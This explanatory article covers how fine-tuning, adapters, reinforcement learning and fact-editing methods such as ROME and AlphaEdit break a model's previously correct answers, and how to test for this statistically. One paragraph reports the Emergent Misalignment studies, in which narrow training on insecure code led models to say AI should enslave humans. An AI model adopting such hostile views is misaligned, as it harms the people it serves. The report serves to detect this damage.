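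Singh proposes that anyone who claims equivalence should report five things, and intends the standard for any two similar models:

1. Declare a margin.
2. Run the paired equivalence test at that margin.
3. Report churn beside the net change.
4. State how many items the test used and how many it needed.
5. Release the item-by-item results.

The fifth is the easiest, since the results for a few thousand items fit in a few megabytes, and it lets other people check the rest.

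### Confidence bounds on the break rate

Like McNemar's test, an equivalence test checks only the net difference in accuracy. Two models can pass it with a narrow margin even when hundreds of answers break, so a developer who wants to limit broken answers has to test the break rate separately, using only the items the baseline got right.

Suppose that none of n such answers broke. If the true break rate were b, this would happen with probability (1 − b)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of b at which that probability falls to 5%:

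upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Steering touched six correct decisions in Qwen3-8B and broke none of them, which gives a 95% upper bound of 39% on the rate at which it breaks correct decisions. If it broke none of a larger number n, the bound would be close to 3 ÷ n.

Turned around, the formula gives the number of previously right answers needed to show that the break rate is below a chosen limit. Each broken answer raises the requirement:

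| Limit on the break rate | None broken | One broken | Two broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

A developer needs 299 right answers with no breaks to show a break rate below 1%, or 473 with one break. In the running example, 60 of 800 right answers broke, so the upper bound on the break rate is about 9.2%.

Unlike the net change, the break rate includes the noise floor. If rerunning the unchanged model breaks 50 of 800 right answers, testing more items won't bring the measured rate below 1%. The evaluator then has to run both models several times on each item and count only the answers that reliably got worse.

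### Testing many subgroups

An overall result can hide damage to one subject or language, so evaluators also test subgroups separately. With 20 independent subgroups and no real effects, there is up to a 64% chance that at least one will have a p-value below 0.05. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0025 for 20 tests. The result of 19 fixed hazards against 4 broken ones has a p-value of 0.0026, so it would narrowly miss that threshold.

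Holm's method is less strict and gives the same protection. For 20 tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 ÷ 20, the next smallest with 0.05 ÷ 19, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The Norwegian study used it on five secondary measures, and only one remained significant, which was how often a model gave a value that took effect only after the date in the question. On 31 items only Gemma 4 did this, and on 4 items only Borealis 2 did.

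These corrections prevent false alarms but make it easier to miss real damage, which is often the worse mistake in a guard set. The problem is greatest in small subgroups. If only five answers in a subgroup changed, p can't fall below 0.06 even if all five broke, and meeting the threshold for 20 subgroups takes at least ten changed answers, even if they all changed in the same direction. Kotawala recommends choosing the comparisons before looking at any p-values. Limiting them to the subgroups that matter most also reduces the number of items needed, because showing a break rate below 1% in all 20 at once, with the same correction, would take 597 unbroken answers in each.

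## What fine-tuning breaks, with all weights or with adapters

Fine-tuning adjusts weights that the model uses for every question, so training on one task can change its answers on any other task. Researchers call the loss of earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting, although the losses are moderate in most published language models.

### Why training on one task changes other answers

At each training step, the software calculates how the error on a few training examples would change if each weight rose slightly. The list of these rates of change is called the gradient. The software then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error.

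A toy model with two weights, 0.5 and −0.6, shows what this does to other answers. It multiplies each of two input numbers by its own weight, adds the results, and answers yes if the total is above zero. One training step on the input (1, 1) adds 0.3 to both weights, which become 0.8 and −0.3.

| Input | Right answer | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the training example | Yes | −0.1, wrong | 0.5, right |
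| (0.5, 1) | No | −0.35, right | 0.1, wrong |
| (1, −1) | Yes | 1.1, right | 1.1, right |

The second input breaks because it resembles the training example. The third doesn't move at all, because the changes to the two weights cancel out. A language model has billions of weights, but for a small step much the same rule holds:

change in error on another item ≈ −step size × (gradient on the training example · gradient on the other item)

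The dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding the results. The other item improves if the sum is positive and gets worse if it is negative.

Weights of 1 and −0.7 would have given the correct answer on all three inputs. Training did not favour them, because the error it minimises covers only the training examples and so does not penalise changed answers on other inputs.

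Fine-tuning a language model also causes damage by changing the output distribution, the probabilities the model gives to all possible answers. These add up to 100%, so making one kind of answer more probable makes others less probable. If all the training answers are computer code, code becomes more probable after other prompts too. As with compression, the correct answers most easily lost are those where the model's top two answers were nearly tied.

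### What about 30 trained models broke and fixed

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, counted broken and fixed answers in about 30 pairs of published models, each a model before and after further training. They used 12 benchmarks covering nearly 100 subjects, and the 2026 version adds six sets of maths problems. They ran every test at least three times, with some randomness in the answers.

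The figures below come from tables in an earlier version of the paper by Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025). They are percentages of all items, corrected for lucky guesses. A base model has only learned to predict text, while an instruction-tuned model has also learned to follow requests.

| Training | Models | Broken | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| More pretraining on code or maths | 5 | 6.4–12.9% | 4.2–6.3% |
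| Instruction tuning | 9 | 6.7–13.0% | 7.4–11.4% |
| Reasoning training of a base model | 5 | 5.4–21.4% | 6.7–15.4% |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, little data | 5 | 2.6–7.7% | 5.8–9.1% |
| The same, much data | 7 | 1.3–28.8% | 1.4–9.7% |

Further pretraining on code or maths broke more answers than it fixed in all five models. Instruction tuning fixed more than it broke in the five general-purpose models, but broke more than it fixed in the four code models. Reasoning training on little data fixed more than it broke in every case.

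These percentages understate the loss for a weak model, which has fewer right answers to lose. In the worst case, OpenMath2, 28.8% of all items went from right to wrong, but the baseline had answered only 54.5% correctly, so about half of its right answers were lost. (The tables list OpenMath2 among models trained from an instruction-tuned one, but the baseline scores are those of the Llama base model.) QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, lost about 7% of its baseline's right answers.

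Training improved answers in some subjects and harmed them in others. In a Llama model that learned to reason from DeepSeek's R1, training fixed 35.0% of the maths items and broke 3.3%. In the culture category, it fixed 2.8% and broke 29.0%. Culture had the largest losses in many of the models, but the category contains only two tasks, one about sports and one about recommending films, so these losses are weak evidence that models lose cultural knowledge in general.

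Some of the broken answers are probably formatting problems. Harmon and colleagues found that a code model might answer a question about a US president and then add a block of code, which made the answer hard to extract. Other code models gave a number where the test wanted a letter. The apparent losses were much larger when code models were tested without worked examples in the prompt. Using another language model to extract the answers reduced the worst outlier but did not change the overall pattern.

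Some comparisons are also harder to interpret because the prompt changed along with the model. Base models received a few worked examples, while instruction-tuned models received only instructions, which affects the rows for instruction tuning and for reasoning training of a base model. Harmon and colleagues conclude that much of the gain from training base models reflects better instruction following. The other three rows, apart from OpenMath2, are easier to interpret because both models in a pair received the same kind of prompt.

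The 2026 version also sorts the reasoning models by their training data. Models trained on one or two subjects broke more answers than models trained on a mixture. Models trained on little data broke few answers, but among those trained on a lot, the amount of data didn't predict how many broke. These finished models also differ in other ways, so comparing them can't show that broader data was the reason fewer answers broke. That explanation is plausible, though, because a wider mixture penalises changes on more kinds of input.

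### Correcting for lucky guesses

On a multiple-choice test, a model may guess right before training and wrong afterwards without having lost any knowledge. Harmon and colleagues try to subtract such cases. They assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the k options. Each wrong answer is then a failed guess, and for every k − 1 failed guesses there should be one lucky one. With accuracy a₀ before training and a₁ after it:

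lucky share before = (1 − a₀) ÷ (k − 1)

chance breaks = lucky share before × (1 − a₁)

adjusted breaks = measured breaks − chance breaks, or zero if that is negative

The correction for fixed answers swaps the roles of the two models but is the same amount, (1 − a₀) × (1 − a₁) ÷ (k − 1), so it doesn't alter the net change unless one of the results is cut off at zero. The share of answers the model truly knew beforehand is (k × a₀ − 1) ÷ (k − 1), which is the most it could forget.

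The paper's example is wrong. Accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, and both versions of the paper give forgetting as 10% before the correction for chance and about 6% after it. But lucky guesses account for 20% ÷ 3, or 6.7%, of the original answers, and multiplying that by the later error rate of 30% gives 2% lost by chance. The adjusted figure should be 8%.

Even the 10% figure is correct only if training fixed no wrong answers. Training could have broken between 10% and 30% of the answers and still produced these two scores. Under the paper's assumptions, chance alone should fix 2%, so training would have to break 12% for accuracy to fall by ten points.

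The formula usually subtracts too little, which is a larger problem. If an unchanged model scores 80% on both runs, it gets 73.3% of the items right without guessing and guesses on the other 26.7%. On each guessed item, the chance of a right guess followed by a wrong one is 1/4 × 3/4, so 5% of all items will appear to break. The formula subtracts only 6.7% × 20%, or 1.3%.

The formula treats the items a model doesn't know before training as unrelated to those it doesn't know after, but they are mostly the same items. For an unchanged model that guesses afresh each time, the correct figure is (1 − a) ÷ k. The formula gives this figure when the model guesses on every item, as in the paper's other example of two random classifiers.

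Real models don't make a new random guess each time, so the remaining noise may be small. After the correction, INTELLECT-2, which Harmon and colleagues suspect barely changed in training, went from right to wrong on 1.3% of items and from wrong to right on 1.4%. Noise in that model can't be much larger than this, but weaker models guess more often, so their noise may be larger. Harmon and colleagues also counted only items on which two runs of each model agreed, and the overall pattern was similar. Running the baseline twice, as described earlier, would measure the noise without assumptions about guessing.

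### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that reinforcement learning breaks less than supervised fine-tuning because it keeps the model closer to the original.

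They measure closeness by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For one prompt it is:

KL = sum over all answers of P₀(answer) × log(P₀(answer) ÷ P₁(answer))

P₀ is the probability that the baseline gives an answer and P₁ the probability that the changed model gives it. The researchers average the result over prompts from the new task. Suppose that a question has two acceptable answers, A and B, and two wrong ones:

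| | Baseline | Changed model 1 | Changed model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | 40% | 78.4% | 1% |
| B (right) | 10% | 19.6% | 97% |
| C (wrong) | 30% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| D (wrong) | 20% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| KL from the baseline | | 1.3 | 2.9 |

Both changed models are right 98% of the time. The first keeps the baseline's preference for A over B. Reinforcement learning does roughly this, because it can only reward answers the model already produces. The second learned from a dataset in which every answer happened to be B, and it moved much further from the baseline to reach the same accuracy.

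Shenfeld and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning by training a small Qwen model on maths, science questions or tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They ran each method dozens of times with different settings, so that they could compare models that had learned the new task equally well. Scores on unrelated benchmarks hardly fell with reinforcement learning, but fell substantially with supervised fine-tuning as the new skill improved, most of all when that skill was maths.

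One study investigated the cause of forgetting in a network much smaller than its language models. The network first learned to recognise digits and clothes, then was fine-tuned to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a right answer for an even image, so many different sets of probabilities were equally accurate. A curve based on KL divergence, which measures how far the output probabilities moved from the original network's, explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothes. The size of the weight changes explained 34% to 58%, depending on the measure, and changes in activations explained 52% to 55%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

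Two further experiments separate the effect of KL from that of the training method. In the small network, the researchers calculated the set of right answers closest to the baseline, and supervised fine-tuning on that set caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Of the four methods compared in the science task, the two that trained on the model's current answers caused little forgetting, whether or not they also penalised wrong answers, and the two that trained on fixed answers caused more.

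Shenfeld and colleagues also prove, for a simplified case, that reinforcement learning converges to the closest fully correct solution. The proof measures closeness by KL with P₀ and P₁ swapped, whereas the unswapped version best predicted forgetting. This may not matter much, since the swapped version still explained 93% of the variation in forgetting in the small network. They say they don't know why a larger shift on the new task damages old abilities.

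In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found the same gap between the two methods. They trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles. The supervised examples came from a larger Llama model. The figures are in percentage points, and the loss is the average over tasks the model was not trained on, including safety tests.

| Model and training task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: loss |
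|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Reinforcement learning caused far smaller losses than supervised training in all six rows, and in four of them it also taught the new task about as well or better. In one extreme case, supervised training on arithmetic puzzles cut the rate at which the Llama model's answers beat GPT-4's on a test of conversation from 41.6% to 0%. After reinforcement learning on the same puzzles, the rate was 42.0%.

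Many reinforcement learning systems include a penalty for moving away from the baseline, which could have explained the result. Chen and colleagues removed the penalty, and the losses stayed about the same except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. They conclude that the result comes mainly from training on answers from the current model.

### How well distance predicts forgetting

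Chen and colleagues also tested whether KL predicts forgetting, and found a correlation of only 0.52 across 18 training runs. A straight-line fit therefore explains about 27% of the variation, compared with the 71% that Shenfeld and colleagues report for a curve. The rank correlation is similar, at 0.54, so a few extreme values alone don't explain the low figure.

Part of the disagreement comes from pooling different tasks. KL ranged from 0.4 to 1,255 in these runs and was far higher for puzzles than for knowledge questions. A Llama model with a KL of 71 after reinforcement learning on puzzles lost nothing on other tasks, while a Qwen model with a KL of 3 after supervised training on knowledge questions lost 14 points. A developer therefore can't apply one KL limit to every task.

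Within a single task, KL does better. The 18 runs cover six combinations of model and task, each with one reinforcement learning run and two kinds of supervised fine-tuning. In all six, reinforcement learning had both the lowest KL and the smallest loss. But of the two supervised runs, the one with the higher KL had the larger loss in only two combinations out of six. KL separates the two families of methods, but these results give little reason to trust it for smaller differences. (Chen and colleagues estimated each KL from only 100 examples, so some of the values may be inaccurate.)

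One of the supervised methods also does more damage than the theory predicts. It trains on the original model's own correct answers. *RL's Razor* shows that, of all the distributions that give only correct answers, these come from the one closest to the original model, so training on them should do little damage. But the losses reached 34.6 points, probably because Chen and colleagues drew only five answers per prompt, and a model that memorises a few answers ends up far from the distribution they came from. When they collected fresh answers from the current model at the start of every pass through the data, supervised fine-tuning caused little or no forgetting.

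Harmon and colleagues saw no systematic difference between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning in published reasoning models. Those models differ in their baselines and data, though, so the controlled experiments are better evidence about the method itself. In CapTrack, too, Thede and colleagues saw the most damage from training models to imitate example answers. Models trained with reinforcement learning can still lose correct answers. The maths version of Qwen that broke 21.4% of items had been trained this way, although its main problem was that it ignored the prompt and sometimes wrote in random languages.

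### A theoretical account

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, analyse a model as a mixture of old and new behaviour. Let β be the share of its probability that the model gives to old behaviour. If old and new answers never overlap, the error in supervised training on new data alone is:

error = log(1 ÷ (1 − β)) + error within the new behaviour

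The first term is 1.39 when β is 75%, 0.69 when β is 50%, and zero when β is zero. Training can therefore always lower the error by reducing β, the share of old behaviour, even if the model already performs the new behaviour perfectly. The error is lowest only when the model has no old behaviour left. The paper calls this mass forgetting and proves that it also happens when the old and new behaviours are overlapping bell curves of the same shape.

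For reinforcement learning, they use a target that contains a share α of old behaviour. The corresponding term is then:

β × log(β ÷ α) + (1 − β) × log((1 − β) ÷ (1 − α))

This is smallest when β equals α, so the model keeps the old behaviour. Its outputs within that behaviour can still drift, but exponentially less the further apart the two behaviours are.

The comparison somewhat favours reinforcement learning, because its target includes the old behaviour from the start and the supervised data do not. When Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan mix a share of old examples into the supervised data, that share of the old behaviour survives too. The theory also leaves out prompts. A real model can give new answers to new prompts and old answers to old ones, so the total collapse in the theory is an extreme case. The theory defines the missing penalty precisely, but it can't be used to predict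 how many answers a given training run will break.

Chen and colleagues, who proposed the mixture, show in simulations that the advantage of reinforcement learning depends on the starting point. With a single bell curve that had to stretch or move to reach the new behaviour, the reinforcement-style objective lost slightly more of the old behaviour than the supervised objective did (0.70 against 0.64, on a scale from 0 to 1). With a separate curve already in place for the new behaviour, the reinforcement-style objective lost almost none of the old behaviour, while the supervised objective lost 0.12. When they placed the new target further away, the reinforcement-style objective also began to lose the old behaviour.

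### What an adapter changes

A LoRA adapter adds the product of its two thin matrices, B and A, to the frozen weight matrix W:

W becomes W + BA

For an input x to that layer, a list of activations, the output changes from Wx to Wx + B(Ax). If x has 4,096 activations and the rank is 8, A reduces x to eight numbers and B maps them to 4,096 outputs.

Although the update is small, an adapter changes the output at least slightly for nearly every input, including inputs unrelated to the training task. The output stays the same only if all eight numbers are exactly zero or B happens to cancel them, which almost never happens by accident.

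The size of the effect depends on how much of the input lies along the directions that A picks out. A random input has on average 8/4,096, or 0.2%, of its squared length in those eight directions. But real activations from different texts tend to share some strong directions. If activations from the training examples share them too, the adapter can have a large effect on text unrelated to the task. The low rank limits how many independent ways the layer can change, but not how large the change is or how many prompts it affects.

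### Does LoRA break less than full fine-tuning?

In the best-known comparison, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 models on code and maths with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. They used either about 100,000 examples of requests and answers or up to 20 billion tokens of text. LoRA preserved more of the models' other abilities, but at the usual low ranks it learned substantially less of the new subject. Full fine-tuning produced weight changes with a rank 10 to 100 times higher than typical LoRA settings.

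In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) compared the dominant directions of the weight matrices before and after training. LoRA added strong new directions that had little in common with any of the original ones, which they call intruder dimensions, while full fine-tuning did not. Weakening these directions after training restored some of the lost abilities. They too find that LoRA forgets less overall than full fine-tuning, but their results suggest that a low rank doesn't make an update safe.

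One possible explanation for LoRA's smaller losses is that it learned less. Chen and colleagues did not compare adapters, but they found a similar tradeoff in supervised fine-tuning. When they cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, from 0.0001 to 0.00001, the model forgot less but also learned the new task less well, even with more passes through the data.

The learning rate also makes it hard to compare full fine-tuning and LoRA fairly, because the best value differs between them. *LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) found that LoRA needs a rate about ten times as high. At that rate it learned as well as full fine-tuning from small and medium-sized datasets, so LoRA doesn't always learn less. The study did not compare forgetting. Someone who uses the same rate for both methods will probably undertrain the adapter and overestimate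 how well it preserves answers the model already got right.

Another explanation is that LoRA changes the weights less. The size of the change turns out to be a poor guide. Harmon and colleagues report it for four models, as a percentage of the size of the original weights, and it can be set beside the broken answers in their earlier tables:

| Model | Size of the weight change | Broken answers |
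|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 87% | 7.6% |
| OpenThinker3 7B | about 20% | 8.4% |
| OpenThinker 7B | 1.8% | 12.6% |
| s1.1 | 0.6% | 7.7% (7B version) |

OpenThinker's weights changed far less than Qwen2.5-Coder's, but it got more previously correct answers wrong. The models have different baselines and training data, so the table can't isolate the effect of the size of the weight change. Still, the result is consistent with the small-network experiment in *RL's Razor*, where the size of the weight change predicted forgetting much less well than KL did. Shenfeld and colleagues also found that every training method they tried produced full-rank changes, including the methods that caused little forgetting, so preserving old abilities doesn't require a low-rank change.

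There is better evidence that the new dominant directions cause damage, because weakening them restores some of what the model lost. Similarly, in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, removing the strongest component of each weight update brought old facts back. But these directions can't explain why full fine-tuning forgets more than LoRA, because full fine-tuning doesn't create them. They may explain why some adapters do more damage than others.

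Comparing an adapter with a fully fine-tuned model is useful to a developer when both have learned the target task equally well, each with its own best learning rate. LoRA is a reasonable first choice because it does better in the direct comparisons and a separate adapter is easy to remove, but its low rank doesn't remove the need for a guard set. Mixing in old data, adding a penalty to the adapter's training or averaging the old and new weights may reduce the damage further.

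### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour in areas that seem unrelated to the training data. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. On a selected set of unrelated questions, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the training requests said the insecure code was for a computer security class, so the code alone was not the cause. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect with a single rank-1 adapter and in models as small as half a billion parameters. The version of the original work published in *Nature* in January 2026 reported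 rates of up to 50% in some models, and several groups had reproduced the effect by then. A guard set for a narrow fine-tune should therefore include open-ended questions about unrelated subjects, because a test of knowledge or coding could miss this damage.

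## What editing single facts breaks

ROME edits a fact by changing only one matrix, but the edit can still make the model's correct answers about other things wrong, and the formula for the change shows why.

### A layer as a store of keys and values

ROME works on the feed-forward part of one layer, which has two matrices. The first turns the incoming vector into a long list of activations, and the second turns that list into the vector that the layer adds to the token. Meng and colleagues treat the second matrix, W, as a store of facts. The activations going in are a key, and the vector coming out is a value:

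value = W × key

To decide where to edit, "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" added noise to the subject's name in 1,000 factual prompts, which lowered the probability GPT-2 XL gave to the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. The paper then restored one internal vector at a time to its value without the noise. Restoring a single middle-layer vector at the last token of the name brought back 8.7 points on average. The paper concluded that middle layers look up facts about the subject at that token.

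Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

1. Find the key, k\*. ROME runs the model on the name "Space Needle" after 50 short random pieces of text and averages the activations at the name's last token.
2. Find the new value, v\*. ROME searches for a vector that makes the model predict "Paris", with a penalty for changing its predictions after "Space Needle is a".
3. Change W so that it returns v\* for k\*:

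new W = W + (v\* − Wk\*) × (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ ÷ (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) adds a matrix that is a column of numbers times a row of numbers, so it has rank one. The matrix C records which directions keys commonly take in ordinary text, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from a sample of Wikipedia.

### Why other answers move

Multiplying the new matrix by some other key, k, shows how far the layer's output moves for that key:

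shift for k = (v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) ÷ (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The first factor is the full shift from the old value to the new one. The rest is a single number, the share of that shift that k receives. This share is 1 for the edited key and zero only if k has no overlap with the edited key, as weighted by C⁻¹. Any input whose key resembles the Space Needle's therefore gets part of the shift towards Paris.

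The key also identifies the subject rather than the question, so a prompt about the Space Needle's architect gets nearly the whole shift too. This is why ROME needs the penalty in step 2.

To see what C does, suppose each key has two numbers and the edited key is (1, 1). Suppose also that the first number is usually twice as large as the second in the sample text, so C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

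| Other key | Share of the shift if C is left out | Share with C |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), a common direction | 50% | 20% |
| (0, 1), a rare direction | 50% | 80% |

C moves the disturbance from directions that are common in the Wikipedia sample to ones that are rare there, but some of those may be common in code or mathematics.

A small shift won't change an answer unless the model's top two options were already close.

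### MEMIT and AlphaEdit

MEMIT extends ROME to thousands of facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Moir*, give its formula for one layer:

change to W = R K₁ᵀ (KₚKₚᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ + λC)⁻¹

K₁ holds the keys of the new facts, and Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits. R holds the difference between each new fact's target value and its current value, and λ sets how strongly the edit protects ordinary text. A larger λ makes the shifts on ordinary keys smaller but does not guarantee that they are zero. Each new fact adds a small shift to other keys, and these shifts can add up over thousands of edits.

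AlphaEdit tries to remove the shifts on ordinary keys altogether. It looks for directions that the keys in the sample text never use, and builds a matrix P that keeps only those directions of any vector. For an ordinary key k₀, Pk₀ is then zero, so:

(W + ΔP)k₀ = Wk₀ + Δ(Pk₀) = Wk₀

In theory, the layer returns exactly the old value however large the change Δ is, but in practice the protection is approximate. Real keys use nearly every direction at least slightly, so someone has to choose a cut-off below which a direction counts as unused. Kwon and colleagues tried four cut-offs for each model. Whatever the cut-off, the layer's output for ordinary keys still shifts a little. The equation also holds only for keys like those in the sample. AlphaEdit calculates P once, from the unedited model, although thousands of edits can change the keys themselves. Suresh and Hariharan point out that the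 original theory doesn't cover long sequences of edits (*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, 2026).

### The standard scores

Researchers usually judge an edit by three scores. Reliability, or edit success, measures whether the model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit. Generalisation measures whether it also gives that answer to rewordings of the prompt. Locality, or specificity, measures whether its answers to other prompts stay the same.

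Locality is the only metric that tests for answers the edit broke, and it usually measures whether the model's answers to a few prompts stayed the same, not whether they are correct. A wrong answer that stays the same counts as a success, and an editor that changes nothing scores 100%.

CounterFact, the dataset of 21,919 false statements that Meng and colleagues built for testing edits, uses a different version of this test. Its neighbour prompts are about other subjects that share the original answer. If an edit moves the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris, for example, a neighbour prompt might be about the location of Pike Place Market, which is also in Seattle. The edited model passes if it gives "Seattle" a higher probability than "Paris", even if its most probable answer is "Boston" or nonsense.

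The neighbour prompts also never mention the edited subject. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, built a variant called CounterFact+ by placing the edited statement in front of each one. Instead of "The native language of Montesquieu is", the prompt becomes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The right answer is still French. They made one edit at a time to GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, and measured how often it preferred the right answer to the edited one:

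| Version of GPT-J | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 83% | 63% |
| ROME | 79% | 33% |
| MEMIT | 82% | 40% |
| Fine-tuning of one layer | 79% | 54% |

The unedited model also does worse on the new prompts, probably because a sentence ending in "English" makes "English" more likely to come next. The fair comparison is therefore between the edited and unedited models in the same column. ROME lowers the score by four points on the original test and by 30 on CounterFact+, while MEMIT lowers it by one and 23. The 30-point drop means that at least 30 in every 100 neighbour answers went from right to wrong with ROME.

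The formula suggests that this happens because Montesquieu's key overlaps only partly with the edited one, while a prompt that names Danielle Darrieux triggers the whole shift, which attention can then carry to later tokens. In another of their examples, they edited a small GPT-2 model to place the Louvre in Rome. When a prompt mentioned the Louvre first, the model completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". Anyone who asks an edited model about the Louvre and then changes the subject creates the same situation.

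Fine-tuning one layer looks safest on CounterFact+, but earlier tests found it worse at carrying the new fact over to rewordings.

### Single edits that wrecked a model

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) found in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* that a single edit could ruin a model. They applied four editing methods to three models, starting from the original model for each edit. They then checked each edited model's perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average −log(probability) of the actual tokens. They counted a perplexity above 1,000 as a collapse.

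ROME caused such collapses with 77 CounterFact edits in GPT-2 XL, 85 in GPT-J and 21 in Llama 2. The worst edit raised GPT-J's perplexity from 50 to about 184,000 and lowered its score on a two-option test of physical common sense from 75% to 52%, about the same as guessing. In the GPT models, the subjects of the edits that caused collapses were mostly single common words at the start of the prompt, such as "Minecraft" or "Canada". In Llama 2, the subjects were usually names ending in a full stop, such as "Clint Murchison, Jr."

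Locality scores did not reliably show whether an edit had damaged the model. One edit to GPT-2 XL, about an Apple product called Motion, got a perfect locality score even though the model had collapsed. Another, which changed Vanderbilt University's location to Toronto, scored zero on locality but left the model's common-sense score practically unchanged.

A bug in ROME's code probably caused part of the problem. The same group later noted that the code used keys inconsistently, and switched to a corrected version. ROME divides by k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*, so if the code mixes two versions of the key, the divisor can be close to zero and the change to W becomes very large. That would fit Yang and colleagues' finding that the weights changed much more in a collapsed model than in a stable one.

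### Test settings that inflate success

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether edits work when someone simply asks the edited model a question. They took 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets and edited each model on the ones it had got wrong. Success was about 96% on standard editing tests, but on ordinary question-answering tests it averaged 38.5% across six methods on Llama 2.

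Four habits of the standard tests account for the gap. The test prompt is identical to the edit prompt, with no instructions around it. The test supplies the correct earlier tokens of the answer, a practice called teacher forcing, so after "Horacio" the model only has to produce "Coppola". It cuts the output to the length of the correct answer, and it gives partial credit for matching tokens. On 3,000 questions with Llama 3, Yang and colleagues changed these settings in turn:

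| Test setting (each row keeps the changes above it) | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four standard settings | 98.5% | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| Instructions before the question | 93.0% | 90.7% | 41.2% |
| Model writes the whole answer itself | 85.1% | 78.6% | 3.6% |
| Another model judges the answer | 78.3% | 70.4% | 0.3% |
| Model decides when to stop | 55.6% | 52.9% | 0.0% |

GRACE stores its edits in a separate module and leaves the original weights unchanged. Letting the model stop on its own had the largest effect on ROME and MEMIT. Edited models often gave the right answer and then continued with repetition or errors, as in "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd".

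Yang and colleagues then made 1,000 edits one after another. With ROME or MEMIT, Llama 3 answered almost none of the edited questions correctly, and almost none of its answers to unrelated questions matched its old ones. Locality, the share of answers to unrelated questions that stay the same, averaged 21% across all methods and models, but only about 4% without GRACE. GRACE scored 100% on locality, while at most 2.2% of its edits worked.

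In one study, MEMIT did best when it calculated all the edits in one batch and got worse with smaller batches. This makes results hard to compare across studies, because 1,000 edits made one at a time can be far more destructive than ten batches of 100.

### AlphaEdit up to 10,000 edits

Suresh and Hariharan reproduced AlphaEdit's published results with 2,000 edits, in batches of 100. On Llama 3 8B, 99% of edits succeeded, close to the original paper's figure. The share of neighbour prompts on which the model preferred the right answer fell from 89% to 69%, also as published. The model therefore stopped preferring the right answer on at least a fifth of the neighbour prompts it had previously got right, even when the method worked as intended.

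The experiment then continued to 10,000 edits, with general abilities tested after every 1,000 edits. The figures are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and run from 0 to 1.

| Edits | Llama 3 8B: knowledge | Llama 3 8B: reading questions | Llama 3 8B: refusing correctly | Llama 3.2 3B: knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
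| 3,000 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| 5,000 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| 6,000 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.00 |

Suresh and Hariharan conclude that AlphaEdit is stable up to 3,000 edits and then degrades. That describes the larger Llama model but not the smaller one, which lost most of its measured knowledge within the first 1,000. After 2,000 edits, the standard scores of the two models looked much alike:

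| After 2,000 edits | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Edit success | 99% | 97% |
| Generalisation | 93% | 91% |
| Neighbour prompts | 69% | 66% |
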